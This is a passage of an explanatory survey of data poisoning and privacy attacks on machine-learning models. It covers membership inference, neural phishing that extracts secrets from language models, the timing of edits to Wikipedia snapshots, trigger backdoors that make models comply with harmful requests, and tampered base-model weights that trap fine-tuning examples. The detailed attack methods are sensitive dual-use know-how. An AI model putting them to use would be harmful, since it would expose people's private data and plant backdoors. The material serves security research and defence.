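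*OSLO* (Peng, Maji and colleagues, 2024) showed that a label-only attack can work at low false-positive rates without poison, a question Chaudhari and colleagues had left open. The attacker alters a picture just enough that models not trained on it mislabel it, then submits the altered picture to the victim's model once. If the model still gives the right label, it has probably trained on the original. On CIFAR-100, this attack found 18.9% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. Chameleon found 52.5% in a similar but not identical test, so poison still seems to add a lot.

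The benefit of withholding scores may depend on the kind of model. Wahdany and colleagues ran a label-only attack, without poisoning, on TabPFN, the model that makes predictions from tables. The attack identified an average of 1.4% of members at that rate, barely better than guessing.

*Hide in Plain Sight* (2024) describes a method for auditing training-set membership from predicted labels alone. The method uses correctly labelled poison that makes up 0.1% of the data, so an attacker may not need wrong labels or confidence scores.

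### Poison that makes membership tests wrong

People also use membership tests as evidence. An author may want to prove that a company trained a language model on a novel, or a company may want to show an auditor that its training data included people from a minority group. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who poisons the training data to make such tests give the wrong answer.

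It is often unclear what membership means for text. If a training set contains a close paraphrase of a paragraph but not the paragraph itself, an exact-match definition classes the paragraph as a non-member. Some researchers therefore prefer a looser definition, in which a text x is a member of dataset D if

d(x, x′) ≤ r for at least one text x′ in D

where d measures the distance between two texts and r is the largest distance that still counts as a match. Mangaokar and colleagues tried four versions. Two texts could match by sharing a run of seven tokens (words or parts of words), by having similar meanings as measured by another model, by needing few edits to turn one into the other, or by being identical.

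To make a non-member look like a member, the attacker replaces tokens in a copy of the target text until it no longer counts as a match, choosing replacements that keep the model's internal response close to its response to the original. Training on the altered text then affects the test almost as much as training on the target would. To make a member look like a non-member, the attacker uses text that counts as a match but teaches the model almost nothing about the target. Under the seven-token definition, the attacker can create such a text by inserting seven consecutive tokens from the target into an unrelated text.

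The paper's main theorem concerns a test's advantage, which is its average score for a text when the text is a member minus its average score when it is not:

advantage without poison + advantage under the worst poison ≤ δ

Here δ measures how imperfectly the poisoned texts imitate the ones they stand in for, and it is zero when the imitation is perfect. In that case, if a test normally scores members two points higher than non-members, an attacker can make it score members at least two points lower. The better a test works on clean data, the more wrong an attacker can make it. The theorem does not prove that good imitations exist, which is a question for experiments.

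The researchers fine-tuned Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, on 100,000 Wikipedia passages and 500 test texts (members), and held out another 500 (non-members). They used one poisoned text for each member and ten for each non-member. The table shows the AUC of a test that compares the model's loss on a text with another model's loss. This test performed best on clean data in most settings. AI4Privacy contains texts with personal details, and AGNews contains news.

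| What counts as a match | AI4Privacy, clean | AI4Privacy, poisoned | AGNews, clean | AGNews, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven shared tokens | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| Similar meaning | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Few edits | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Identical text | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.03 |

An AUC below 0.5 means that the test usually ranks non-members above members. The result for identical texts is the least surprising, because the model trained on ten near-copies of each non-member and one copy of each member. Models with 2.7 and 12 billion parameters gave similar results for seven shared tokens. Poisoning also reversed the result of a method that combines several tests to judge a whole collection of texts. The members' p-value rose from 0.007 with clean data, which is strong evidence that the model had trained on them, to 0.999 with poison, while the non-members'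 fell below 0.001.

False accusations are the more realistic danger. A disgruntled author could post altered passages online, wait for a company to collect them, and then use a membership test to support a lawsuit. Hiding a true member is harder. The theorem and the experiments assume the attacker can replace the matching texts in the training set, but someone who can only add texts can't remove the originals. The experiments also covered only fine-tuning, where a few poisoned texts make up a larger share of the data than in pretraining.

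Even on clean data, an AUC of about 0.65 would be weak evidence in court. Poisoning makes the evidence harder to interpret because a judge or auditor usually can't know who else contributed to the training data. The attackers in the earlier experiments could correct for their own poison by adding it to their shadow models, but an outside examiner doesn't know what to add. If the company kept a record of its training data, searching that record would be a more direct way to settle the dispute.

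## Poisoned text that makes language models memorize other people's secrets

Language models learn from plain text by predicting each token from the ones before it, so an attacker has no labels to flip. The nearest equivalent is a sentence with a false ending. The attacker can also go beyond inferring whether someone else's text was in the training data and try to extract a whole card number or password from it.

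### Finding one number among a million

Tramèr and colleagues tried this on small versions of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They trained the models on WikiText-2, about three million tokens of Wikipedia text, and added canaries, each a passage of 125 tokens (roughly 500 characters) followed by a random six-digit number. After training, the attacker gave the model the passage with each of the million possible numbers and ranked the numbers by the model's loss.

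Each extra bit of exposure halves the number of guesses the attacker needs, starting from a million at zero bits. Ranking by raw loss gave an average exposure of only 3.1 bits, less than one digit's worth of information. The trouble is that any language model considers 123456 or 000000 much likelier than 418463, whether or not it has trained on 418463. Shadow models fix this. The attacker trains some models without the canary and scores each candidate number by

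log-probability under the victim's model − average log-probability under the shadow models

A number gets a high score only when the victim's model assigns it a high probability and the other models don't. Using two shadow models raised the exposure to 7.1 bits, and adding more raised it only to 7.4 bits.

### Strange openings and false endings

In prefix poisoning, the attacker chooses the text that comes before the secret. An attacker could do this by designing a form that other people fill in. If the training program joins each conversation into one text, an attacker could also send the victim a message just before the victim types the secret. Secrets leaked much more when they followed text that the model predicted poorly, such as source code or random tokens. Text that was easy to predict made no difference, and neither did passages in Chinese, Russian or other foreign languages, which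 already appear in some of the Wikipedia articles.

Suffix poisoning suits an attacker who knows the opening passage but can't change it. The attacker adds many copies of the passage to the training data, each followed by a string of zeros. Like mislabelled copies of a photograph, these false endings make the model confident in the wrong answer, so training on the real number changes the model more.

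| Attack, with shadow models | Average exposure | Equivalent number of guesses |
|---|---|---|
| No poison | 7.4 bits | 5,900 |
| 64 false endings | 9.2 bits | 1,700 |
| 64 false endings after a strange opening | 11.4 bits | 370 |

The 64 false endings made up 0.3% of the training text. With both kinds of poison, the median number of guesses needed to find a canary fell 39-fold, from 9,018 to 230. The averages in the table imply a 16-fold drop instead, because some canaries take many more guesses to find than others. The share of canaries the attacker could find within 100 guesses rose from 10% to 42%.

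As with photographs, poison can also replace the shadow models. Poison alone raised exposure from 3.1 to 7.3 bits, about as much as shadow models alone.

The attacker must know at least the last eight tokens before the secret, or about six English words, but not the whole passage. Poisoning didn't help when the attacker knew fewer tokens. The attack also requires the model's loss on every candidate secret. This is manageable for a million candidates, but a 12-digit number has a trillion possible values, and a chatbot normally returns only text, not losses.

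### Teaching a model to phish

*Teach LLMs to Phish* (Panda, Choquette-Choo et al., 2024) demonstrates neural phishing, an attack that gets a language model to write out a secret from its training data. In the paper's example, a company fine-tunes a model on its emails, chat messages and internal wikis. The attacker knows neither the secret nor the exact words around it.

1. The attacker gets a few dozen harmless-looking passages into the training text. One might be a short biography of Alexander Hamilton that ends with "social security number is not:" and some invented digits.
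2. Later in training, the model meets a real person's details, which end in a real number.
3. The attacker prompts the finished model with similar details, and the model continues with the number.

In most experiments, the researchers fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on the Enron emails. They trained it on one poisoned passage per step and then on a 12-digit secret, which appeared twice, 100 steps apart. They counted a success only if the model produced all 12 digits, and they repeated each test at least 100 times with new poison and secrets.

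In the hardest version for the attacker, the poison consisted of unrelated everyday messages, about groceries or concert tickets, with a number at the end. With fifty of these messages, the attacker extracted the secret 10% of the time, but never succeeded without poison. Many of the failed attempts still got the first six to nine digits right.

Adding more poison eventually backfired, because the model memorized the attacker's invented digits and repeated those. The researchers first tried to fix this by putting the word "not" before the digits. This raised success to about 15%, and success then kept growing as they added more poisoned passages, up to 500.

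### What the attacker has to know

An attacker who roughly knows what text surrounds the secret is much more likely to extract it. When the attacker guessed only that the secret would follow some kind of personal biography, poisoning with the Hamilton passage extracted it about 40% of the time. Poison that copied the real opening word for word succeeded two-thirds of the time with only 25 passages. Biographies that resembled the real biography more closely than Hamilton's, without copying it, did no better.

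The attacker doesn't need the exact opening when querying the model either. When Panda and colleagues replaced the name, age, job, city and other details in the prompt with random ones, the attack succeeded more often. The success rate reached about 80% in their best settings, although the paper's abstract reports lower figures of "upwards of 10%" and "at times, as high as 50%".

Several things outside the attacker's control also matter:

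- **Repetition.** A second copy of the secret added about 20 percentage points. The model gave up 21-digit secrets at most 1% of the time if they appeared once, and nearly 20% of the time if they appeared twice.
- **Model size.** Success rose steadily from 1.4 to 2.8 to 6.9 billion parameters.
- **Earlier training.** A model that had finished pretraining leaked more than one that was a third of the way through, provided there was enough poison.

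In the tests behind these three results, the poison had the same opening as the secret. The results therefore show how the risk changes when the attacker knows that opening, and the rates would be lower for an attacker who doesn't.

### Two delays

An attacker who poisons web text can't choose when a company will fine-tune the model. To simulate this, the researchers inserted 50 poisoned passages, trained the model on 10,000 steps of clean Wikipedia text, and only then showed it the secret. The attack still succeeded about 30% of the time when they inserted the poison a third of the way through pretraining, and almost 10% of the time when they inserted it at the end.

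This is the paper's most alarming finding, since it suggests that poison on a public web page could expose a company's private data much later. But this poison also had the same opening as the secret. When the researchers used unrelated sentences, even a short delay weakened the attack because the model quickly forgot what it had learned. The attack can work when the attacker has only a vague idea of the secret text or when there is a long delay, but the main results don't show that it works under both conditions.

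The second delay is between the model training on the secret and the attacker querying the model. By default, the researchers let the attacker query the model after every training step, which no real attacker could do. When they made the attacker wait, the model still produced the secret after 400 more steps but no longer did after 1,000. In a test with ten secrets and stronger poison, the attacker had a more than 20% chance of getting at least one secret after 4,000 steps and no chance after 10,000.

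Forgetting protects a small company less than these figures suggest. Each step covered 64 examples, so 1,000 steps covered 64,000, and many private datasets are probably smaller than that. In a longer run, the secrets that appear last in training are the most exposed.

The poison also has to come before the secret, and the researchers worry that similar poison seen afterwards could make the model forget the secret. A victim who shuffles all the data together would therefore spoil part of an attack on the fine-tuning set.

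### Why the lesson carries over

The poison contains nothing about the victim. Panda and colleagues propose that it works by training the model in a general habit of memorizing the digits that follow a personal description. Ordinary memorization is more specific, linking a particular opening to a particular continuation, usually after many repetitions.

Two observations support the researchers' explanation. Prompts with the wrong name and city still extract the number, which a word-for-word link would not explain. What the model learns from the poison also transfers between kinds of secret. For example, poison ending in "you can reach me at" helps to extract a card number. The researchers also think that a model that already predicts ordinary text well has less left to learn from it and so memorizes the secret faster, which would explain why bigger and longer-trained models leak more.

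The study tested only the models' behavior, not what had changed inside them. Tramèr and colleagues found that a string of zeros was the best false ending, but in the phishing experiments zeros worked less well than random digits, which suggests that the mechanism differs from suffix poisoning. Perhaps the model needs to be trained on numbers that look like real secrets.

### Filters, duplicates and dummy numbers

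Panda and colleagues got around the obvious defence, deduplication, which removes repeated passages from training data. They changed ten details in each poisoned biography so that all 100 were different, and the attack still worked. The deduplication software they considered looks for repeated stretches of at least 50 tokens, but the biographies shared only a 12-digit number.

The researchers discuss other defences without testing them. A filter could delete every 12-digit number, but the attacker can evade it by putting a space after every third digit, and deleting all numbers would make the model worse at arithmetic. The company could plant dummy secrets, such as a card number made entirely of ones, in the hope that the model would output those instead. Differential privacy should also help, but the researchers thought no existing method could fine-tune a model with billions of parameters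 with it without making the model much less useful.

Real secrets can be removed before training without recognising the poison, but automatic tools miss some of them. The paper cites a 2023 study in which phone numbers and other details could still be extracted after a widely used Microsoft tool had cleaned the data.

### Larger models in 2026

Panda and colleagues expected models with 70 billion parameters or more to be much more vulnerable, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of their experiment at that size. The closest follow-up is *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, which tested a different attack on models with up to 13 billion parameters.

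This attacker knows the form of a record, for example "SSN number for Alice is", but not the number. The aim is to make every wrong number unlikely after those words, so that the true one stands out once the victim trains on it. Simply adding wrong numbers would have the opposite effect, because training makes whatever it sees more likely. The attacker therefore puts a few extra tokens q in front of each false record, chosen to minimise

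1 − cos(∇ℓ(s′ | q + x), −∇ℓ(s′ | x))

Here x is the known text, s′ is a wrong number, ℓ is the loss, and cos measures how closely two directions align. The victim's training follows the first gradient on the poisoned record. Following the second, with its minus sign, would make s′ less likely after x alone. If the two align, ordinary training on the poisoned record pushes the model away from s′.

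The researchers planted 100 secrets and added 100 poisoned records for each one. The table gives the share of secrets that the model gave more than a certain probability. If a secret's probability is above 50%, an attacker who samples two answers has at least a 75% chance of seeing it.

| Model | Above 10%, no poison | Above 10%, poisoned | Above 50%, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 (82 million parameters) | 2% | 92% | 54% |
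| GPT-2 Medium (355 million) | 15% | 100% | 76% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 (13 billion) | 0% | 100% | 98% |

Scores on standard tests of reasoning hardly changed. The Llama models leaked only when poisoned. It's unclear from these results whether model size itself increases the risk, because the researchers fine-tuned all the weights in the GPT-2 models but only a small set of added weights in the Llama models.

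The attack also requires more from the attacker than neural phishing does. The attacker needs the exact words before the secret and a substitute model with the same architecture as the victim's. The victim models were trained for 20 passes over the data, which is a lot. The attacker also has to use the right amount of poison. In a test on one secret number, 50 poisoned records raised its probability to only 9% and 100 raised it to 44%, but 500 or more weakened the attack.

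*Loss Landscape Poisoning* also claims that a variant of the attack defeats differential privacy, a claim that deserves scepticism. The model trained with DP-SGD never wrote out the secret number, but the true number came first when candidates were ranked by how much the loss rose after a few digits were changed. In this test the attacker had altered the training procedure itself, and the number came first only when the noise was so weak that ε was infinite, which means differential privacy guaranteed nothing. At ε = 10 the true number was in the top 100 but scored below the average of the decoys, so that ranking reveals next to nothing. The poisoned model was also very bad at predicting text at that setting. The experiment does show that running DP-SGD with very little noise is unsafe even if the model never repeats a secret.

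### Getting poison into web text

Poisoning research usually assumes that the attacker can get text into the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested how hard that is in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, which anyone can buy and use to serve different images. For $60 a year, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of either of two datasets with hundreds of millions of images.

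For text, Wikipedia is the more relevant target. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots of the site, which Wikipedia takes twice a month. The snapshot program goes through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can predict to the minute when it will reach a given page. An edit made just before then stays in the snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer soon removes it from the live page.

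*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) starts from an estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in this way. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the training text for OLMo, an open language model, so the attacker could control about 0.27% of that training text. Neural phishing used far less text, at most a few hundred sentences.

Carlini and colleagues told Wikipedia and the dataset maintainers about these weaknesses, and six of the ten image datasets adopted checks that detect changed files. They also looked for signs that anyone had already bought expired domains to poison two of the datasets, and found none.

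### How few documents are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 were too few. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained the models from scratch. For the largest model, 250 documents amounted to 0.00016% of the training text. Older work had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison.

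This study did not test leakage. The poison taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. In further experiments, it taught them to switch from English to German or to comply with harmful requests. In each case, the poisoned documents demonstrated the exact behavior the attacker wanted. A phishing attacker needs the model to memorize a number that is in none of the poisoned documents and that the model will see only later. The figure of 250 is therefore weak evidence of how much poison phishing would take, though it is evidence against the idea that a huge training set dilutes poison enough to make it harmless.

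It is less certain whether the effect would last. The German backdoor weakened as Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, and they did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues tested this on models with up to 7 billion parameters. Three of their four attacks survived when 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, and the gibberish attack survived even at 0.001%. One of the surviving attacks made the model repeat its prompt after a trigger, which can expose private instructions in the current conversation but doesn't recover training data.

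The phishing experiments also inserted the poisoned passages in consecutive training steps, one per step. Text planted on the web would be scattered across months of pretraining, with clean data in between. The evidence suggests that neural phishing through public web pages is possible, but no experiment has demonstrated the full attack, from scattered web documents through chatbot training to the theft of a secret.

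Poisoning the fine-tuning data looks more realistic. The attacker could be an employee or customer whose messages go into the company's training set. Such a person knows what wording comes before a card number in colleagues' messages or on forms, can supply 50 short passages without much notice, and doesn't have to wait through 10,000 steps of training on other text. Souly and colleagues found that in fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. This result was again for harmful requests, not for leakage.

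An outsider without that access can still avoid most of the delay by poisoning a pretrained model and publishing it for others to fine-tune, because the victim's private data is then the next data the model is trained on.

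## Tampered weights that store individual fine-tuning examples

Feng and Tramèr showed how an attacker who publishes a tampered base model can later recover whole training examples from the difference between the victim's fine-tuned weights and the original ones.

### An input hidden in a gradient

The attack builds on a weakness in federated learning, where participants send a central server gradients or weight changes instead of their data. In 2021, Fowl and colleagues showed that a dishonest server could alter the model so that these gradients contained the participants' inputs.

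The leak occurs in a single unit of a neural network. The unit multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and replaces a negative result with zero:

h = ReLU(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of input features, w the weights, b the bias, and ReLU the function that turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose that only one example in a batch makes the unit's output positive. The gradients for the unit are then

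∇w = g × x and ∇b = g

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to h. The bias gradient is the number g, and the weight gradient is the same number times the input. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient therefore gives x exactly. The other examples in the batch don't interfere, because the unit's output for them is zero and a small change in its weights would leave it at zero.

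A dishonest server sees the gradients after each round, so it can do this division straight away. An attacker who publishes a base model sees only the final weights, after thousands of updates. If the unit responds to more than one example, their gradients add up and the attacker recovers a blend of the examples. The unit therefore has to stop responding once it has captured an example.

### A unit that closes after one use

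Feng and Tramèr call such a unit a data trap, and compare it to a latch, the circuit that holds a bit in digital memory. Suppose the unit first responds to an example x̂. Stochastic gradient descent with step size η changes the weights by −ηg × x̂ and the bias by −ηg. For any later input x, the unit's value before the ReLU becomes

(w · x + b) − ηg × (x̂ · x + 1)

If this is zero or less for every input, the unit outputs zero, its gradients are zero, and its weights stay as they are until training ends. Two conditions are enough to ensure this:

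- The term x̂ · x + 1 must be positive. The attacker can guarantee this by scaling all features to between 0 and 1, so that the product of two inputs is never negative.
- The gradient g must be positive, and large enough for the subtracted part to outweigh w · x + b.

If an input has two features, (0.2, 0.8), and ηg is 50, the weights change by (−10, −40) and the bias by −50. The attacker, who kept the original values, divides the weight changes by the bias change and recovers (0.2, 0.8). If the next example is (0.6, 0.5), the update has lowered the unit's value for it by 50 × (0.12 + 0.40 + 1) = 76. The reduction is at least 50 for every input in the allowed range, so the unit stays inactive.

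### Why a wrong answer closes the trap

The size of g is easy to control. The attacker connects the trap to the next layer through a very large weight, and g grows in proportion to it. The sign is harder, because it depends on the correct label of the captured example and on a final layer that the victim adds with random weights. Writing a for the large weight, the gradient is

g = a × Σ (sᵢ − yᵢ) × vᵢ

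where sᵢ is the probability that the model gives to category i, yᵢ is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the others, and vᵢ is the weight that links the trap to category i in the final layer.

When a is large, the trap's signal outweighs the rest of the model, and nearly all the probability goes to the category with the largest v. If that category is wrong, the sum is the largest v minus the correct category's v, which is positive, so training corrects the mistake the trap caused by turning the trap down. If that category is right, the sum is close to zero or negative, and the trap stays open.

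The final layer starts out random, so with C categories the favoured one is right with probability 1/C. The gradient is therefore positive with probability 1 − 1/C, or 90% for ten categories and 99.9% for a thousand.

An attacker can improve these odds by publishing a complete classifier, such as one for medical images, that the victim fine-tunes without replacing the final layer. The attacker then links the traps to a category that is unlikely to contain the captured examples. In Feng and Tramèr's tests of this method on a small network, no trap failed to close, even with only ten categories.

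### Setting the threshold

The attacker also has to decide how easily each trap responds. Let p be the share of fine-tuning examples that would activate it, D the size of the dataset and B the batch size. The useful range is

1/D < p ≪ 1/B

If the trap's chance of activating on a given example is below 1/D, where D is the number of fine-tuning examples, it will probably never activate. If that chance is near 1/B, where B is the batch size, two examples in the same batch often activate the trap together, and the attacker recovers a mixture of them.

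Feng and Tramèr tested this on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs in batches of 64, which made the two limits 0.0001 and about 0.016. They set p to 0.001, so ten photographs could activate each trap. The first of the ten to appear in training should close the trap to the others, and the chance that a second is in the same batch is only about 6%.

Because the range is so wide, the attacker needs only a rough idea of the victim's data. The experiments didn't test this directly. The researchers calculated the thresholds from the fine-tuning data itself, but chose loose values to imitate an attacker who has only a similar dataset.

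Different traps need different weights so that they capture different examples. Random weights work, but a trap tends to capture inputs that resemble its weights, so the attacker can also use a real photograph as the weights. The photographs captured this way often had a similar background to it.

The small network had three layers, and 64 of its units were traps. Training consisted of 20 passes over the data, which took more than 3,000 updates. Most of the recovered photographs were indistinguishable from the originals. With ten categories, the formula predicts that about 58 of 64 perfectly calibrated traps will close. Traps that stayed open kept storing new examples and usually ended up unreadable.

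### Capturing a whole sentence or picture

The base models that people download are usually transformers, which are much harder to tamper with. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which for an image are square patches. It represents each token as a list of numbers and passes it through a series of blocks. Feng and Tramèr altered two widely used models, BERT for text and ViT-B/32 for images. Both have 12 blocks and use 768 numbers per token.

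The researchers divided those numbers into three groups. In the image model, 448 carry the ordinary features the victim needs, 256 hold the information to capture and the codes that select it, and 64 carry signals from the traps. The first three blocks prepare the input and run the traps, so the useful part of the model is narrower and shallower than the original.

A simple trap would capture single tokens, perhaps one word from each of many sentences. To capture a complete sentence, the attacker attaches two codes to every token. The position code says where the token stands, and the codes for different positions barely overlap. The sequence code is an average over all tokens in the input, computed by the first attention layer, so every token in a sentence has the same one. A trap responds only if both codes match:

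(match with the trap's position) + (match with the group's sequence code) > threshold

The attacker builds a group of traps, one for each position (49 for an image and 48 for a sentence). All the traps in a group respond to the same sequence code, so they tend to capture tokens from the same example. They also share an output signal, so they receive the same closing gradient.

That signal has to reach the final layer without being lost or damaging the ordinary features. An early block amplifies it, and another step erases the codes, which are no longer needed and would distort the model's predictions. In the image model, the signal then travels along shortcut connections, which add a block's input to its output. The last block averages the signals from all tokens and adds the result to the features used for classification.

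### Layer normalization and GELU

Two standard parts of a transformer interfere with the trap. The first, layer normalization, takes each token's list of numbers, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. A strong trap signal increases the standard deviation, which shrinks everything else in the list and the gradient that is supposed to close the trap.

Feng and Tramèr get around this by adding a large constant K to one group of the numbers. If the two groups have m₁ and m₂ members, the standard deviation becomes

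σ ≈ K × √(m₁ × m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

which hardly depends on the input. With two equal groups and K = 1,000, for example, σ is about 500 for every token. The layer has its own adjustable scale and offset, so the attacker can multiply by 500 again and remove the constant. Each group then passes through almost unchanged, and the larger K is, the less the groups affect each other.

This trick would spoil the ordinary features in most of BERT's blocks unless the attacker retrained the whole model, so the researchers let the normalization weaken the trap signal in those blocks and amplified it again in each one.

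The other obstacle is GELU, a smooth version of ReLU that most transformers use. It isn't completely flat for negative inputs, so a closed trap still picks up faint traces of later examples. Its slope can also be slightly negative, so a gradient that should close the trap may open it instead. But GELU is nearly identical to ReLU for inputs above about 10 or below about −10. The attacker therefore scales up the trap's inputs and uses the next layer to suppress weak signals before they reach the amplifier.

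The attacker can also make a trap close more firmly by setting some of the input features to which it gives zero weight to large constants. These features don't affect which examples activate the trap, but they do affect the size of the closing step, which depends on x̂ · x + 1 and so includes every input feature. The large constants therefore push the trap further down.

### What the transformer traps recovered

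Feng and Tramèr fine-tuned the image model on Caltech 101, a set of photographs in 101 categories, and BERT on TREC, a set of short questions sorted here into 50 types. They trained each model for 12 passes over its dataset.

The recovered photographs were small and grey because the traps stored only an 8 × 8 greyscale version of each patch. Some patches were too bright or too dark, but the objects were recognisable. For BERT, 13 of the 16 reconstructions from one run contained a complete training question. One read "what must a las vegas blackjack dealer do when he reaches 16?" Others had stray words at the end, as in "what causes rust? antarctica?" This happens when a short question leaves the later positions empty and their traps capture words from another question.

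The tampered BERT classified 78% of test questions correctly. The table gives the image model's test accuracy on Caltech 101 with GELU and with a ReLU version, which the researchers made because it is easier to tamper with.

| Version of the image model | GELU | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.0% | 95.1% |
| Reduced to make room for traps | 91.3% | 91.9% |
| With traps | 82.6% | 67.8% |

In the GELU model, making room for the traps lowered accuracy by less than four points, though the researchers first had to retrain the reduced model on a large public dataset. Adding the traps lowered it by almost nine more. The tampered model made more than three times as many errors as the original, and a victim who had fine-tuned a similar model before would probably notice. Feng and Tramèr suggest that an attacker could hide the loss by tampering with a larger, more capable model, but they didn't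 test this.

These results also come only from runs in which the model did not break down. A trap that stays open doesn't harm the rest of the small network, but in a transformer it fires repeatedly and sends huge gradients through weights that the ordinary features depend on. Even traps that close disturb the machinery around them, because fine-tuning changes that machinery's weights too. The researchers tuned the settings over several runs and used fewer traps than there were categories, so that every trap would probably close.

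If 16 groups of traps fail independently and there are 50 categories, the formula gives a probability of 0.98¹⁶, or about 72%, that all 16 groups close. Feng and Tramèr argue that a victim whose fine-tuning failed would try again with other settings. That is reasonable, but the victim might instead switch to a different base model. The claim of "guaranteed success" in the paper's abstract seems too strong for transformers.

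An attacker who only wants fragments of images has an easier task. Traps for single image patches don't need position or sequence codes, so the model is less likely to break, and they can collect pieces of thousands of pictures. Many of the patches recovered from a set of pet photographs were meaningless, but some showed a dog's face.

### Reading a trap through queries

All of this requires access to the fine-tuned weights. But for the small network, Feng and Tramèr also recovered a captured photograph by sending queries to the model.

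In the two-feature example, if the starting values are small enough to ignore, the closed trap computes −10x₁ − 40x₂ − 50. The attacker sends inputs of the form (c, 0) and watches the model's output. The trap has no effect until c falls below −5, when it opens and the large weight on its output changes the model's output sharply. The attacker then calculates the first feature as −1 / −5 = 0.2. Inputs of the form (0, c) open the trap at −1.25, so the second feature is −1 / −1.25 = 0.8.

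Locating each turning point takes two queries. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, so locating the turning points takes about 6,100 queries, and the full attack needed fewer than 10,000. Older methods for copying a model's weights through queries need extremely precise outputs, but this attack works with less precise ones because the trap's signal is so strong.

The attack works only if the attacker can submit negative pixel values, because a closed trap stays closed on every normal image. A service that rejects impossible inputs, or accepts only ordinary image files, would block it. The researchers have not shown that the attack works on a transformer.

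Membership inference through queries is much simpler. A trap that responds only to one known record reveals with near certainty whether the victim trained on that record, which has consequences for differential privacy.

### Where the original traps stop working

The traps in the transformer experiments work only if the victim updates all the weights, trains a classifier, and uses plain stochastic gradient descent. The experiments also ran without dropout, a common technique that randomly disables units during training. Even then, the attacker gets a few dozen examples at most.

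People who fine-tune language models often work differently. Many freeze the base model and train only small added modules, called adapters, because this needs far less memory. They usually train with Adam or its variant AdamW, which adjust the step size for each weight separately, and they often want a model that generates text. Later researchers have addressed some of these differences, but mostly by returning to federated learning, where the attacker sees much more.

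### One neuron for each record

*From Efficiency to Leakage Privacy Backdoor in Federated Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroImprint, an attack carried out by the server that coordinates the training. The server tampers with a single adapter, placed just after the layer that turns tokens into vectors, and leaves the base model unchanged.

Adam makes the basic division much less informative. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size. At the first update the sizes cancel, so every weight moves by the same amount, up or down. In the two-feature example, both weights and the bias would change by the same number, and the basic division would return (1, 1) instead of (0.2, 0.8). After many updates from different examples, even the signs become hard to interpret.

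Shi and colleagues therefore try to ensure that each neuron receives a gradient from only one record. Their adapter works as follows:

1. It compresses each token's numbers, from 768 to 64 in BERT, and joins all the tokens of a record into one long list. A single neuron can then store the whole record.
2. Every neuron has the same random weights r, so all of them compute the same score, r · x. They differ only in their biases, which assign each neuron its own narrow interval of scores.
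3. A custom activation function lets a neuron respond only if the score falls inside its interval. An ordinary ReLU would also activate all the neurons assigned to lower scores.
4. After training, the server divides the change in each neuron's weights by the change in its bias, and looks up which tokens best match the result.

The server uses similar public data to choose intervals that are equally likely to contain a record. Two records can still fall in the same interval by chance, although the paper states that each interval receives at most one. With 800 records and 2,000 equally likely intervals, the probability that a given record has an interval to itself is about (1 − 1/2,000)⁷⁹⁹, or 67%. The measured recovery rates are close to this figure, and they rose with more neurons or fewer records.

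Federated systems often use secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of all participants' updates. The server can get around this too by sending the working adapter only to the victim and giving everyone else a version whose neurons almost never activate. The relevant part of the sum then comes from the victim alone.

### What NeuroImprint recovered

In the main tests, ten participants each held 800 records, and the adapter had 2,000 neurons. The table shows the share of the victim's records that the server recovered from two of the four models. The number in brackets is the average similarity in meaning between the recovered text and the original, where 1 is a perfect match.

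| Dataset | GPT-2, plain gradient descent | GPT-2, AdamW | Llama 3.2 (3 billion), plain gradient descent | Llama 3.2 (3 billion), AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 67% (0.99) | 74% (0.78) | 70% (0.99) | 63% (0.82) |
| Questions about Wikipedia | 64% (0.99) | 73% (0.68) | 75% (1.00) | 72% (0.93) |
| Questions about medical records | 69% (0.96) | 74% (0.81) | 75% (0.97) | 72% (0.85) |
| School mathematics | 61% (0.98) | 65% (0.52) | 61% (0.95) | 64% (0.87) |

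The paper's abstract gives a range of 59% to 79%, although one combination of model and dataset reached only 53%. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, leaked about as many records, and the text recovered under AdamW was generally more accurate.

Many records came back word for word with plain gradient descent, but those recovered with AdamW can contain serious errors. In one medical example, the diagnoses and drug names survived, but many small words and some numbers were wrong. After the researchers had a chatbot tidy up the text, it read well but put the patient's death at 7:20 a.m. in October instead of 2:20 p.m. in January. An attacker could learn a lot about a patient's illnesses from such a record, but couldn't rely on the details.

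Recovery also depends on the server's public data. In the main tests, this data came from the same dataset as the victim's records. When it came from a different dataset, recovery ranged from 25% to 74%. It was lowest when the attacker prepared the adapter with questions about Wikipedia and used it on consumer health questions.

### How hidden the adapter is

NeuroImprint is meant to leave the model's behavior unchanged. The adapter adds the same number to every feature of a token, and layer normalization then removes that number by subtracting the mean. In tests with GPT-2 on news articles, accuracy with and without the attack differed by at most about one percentage point.

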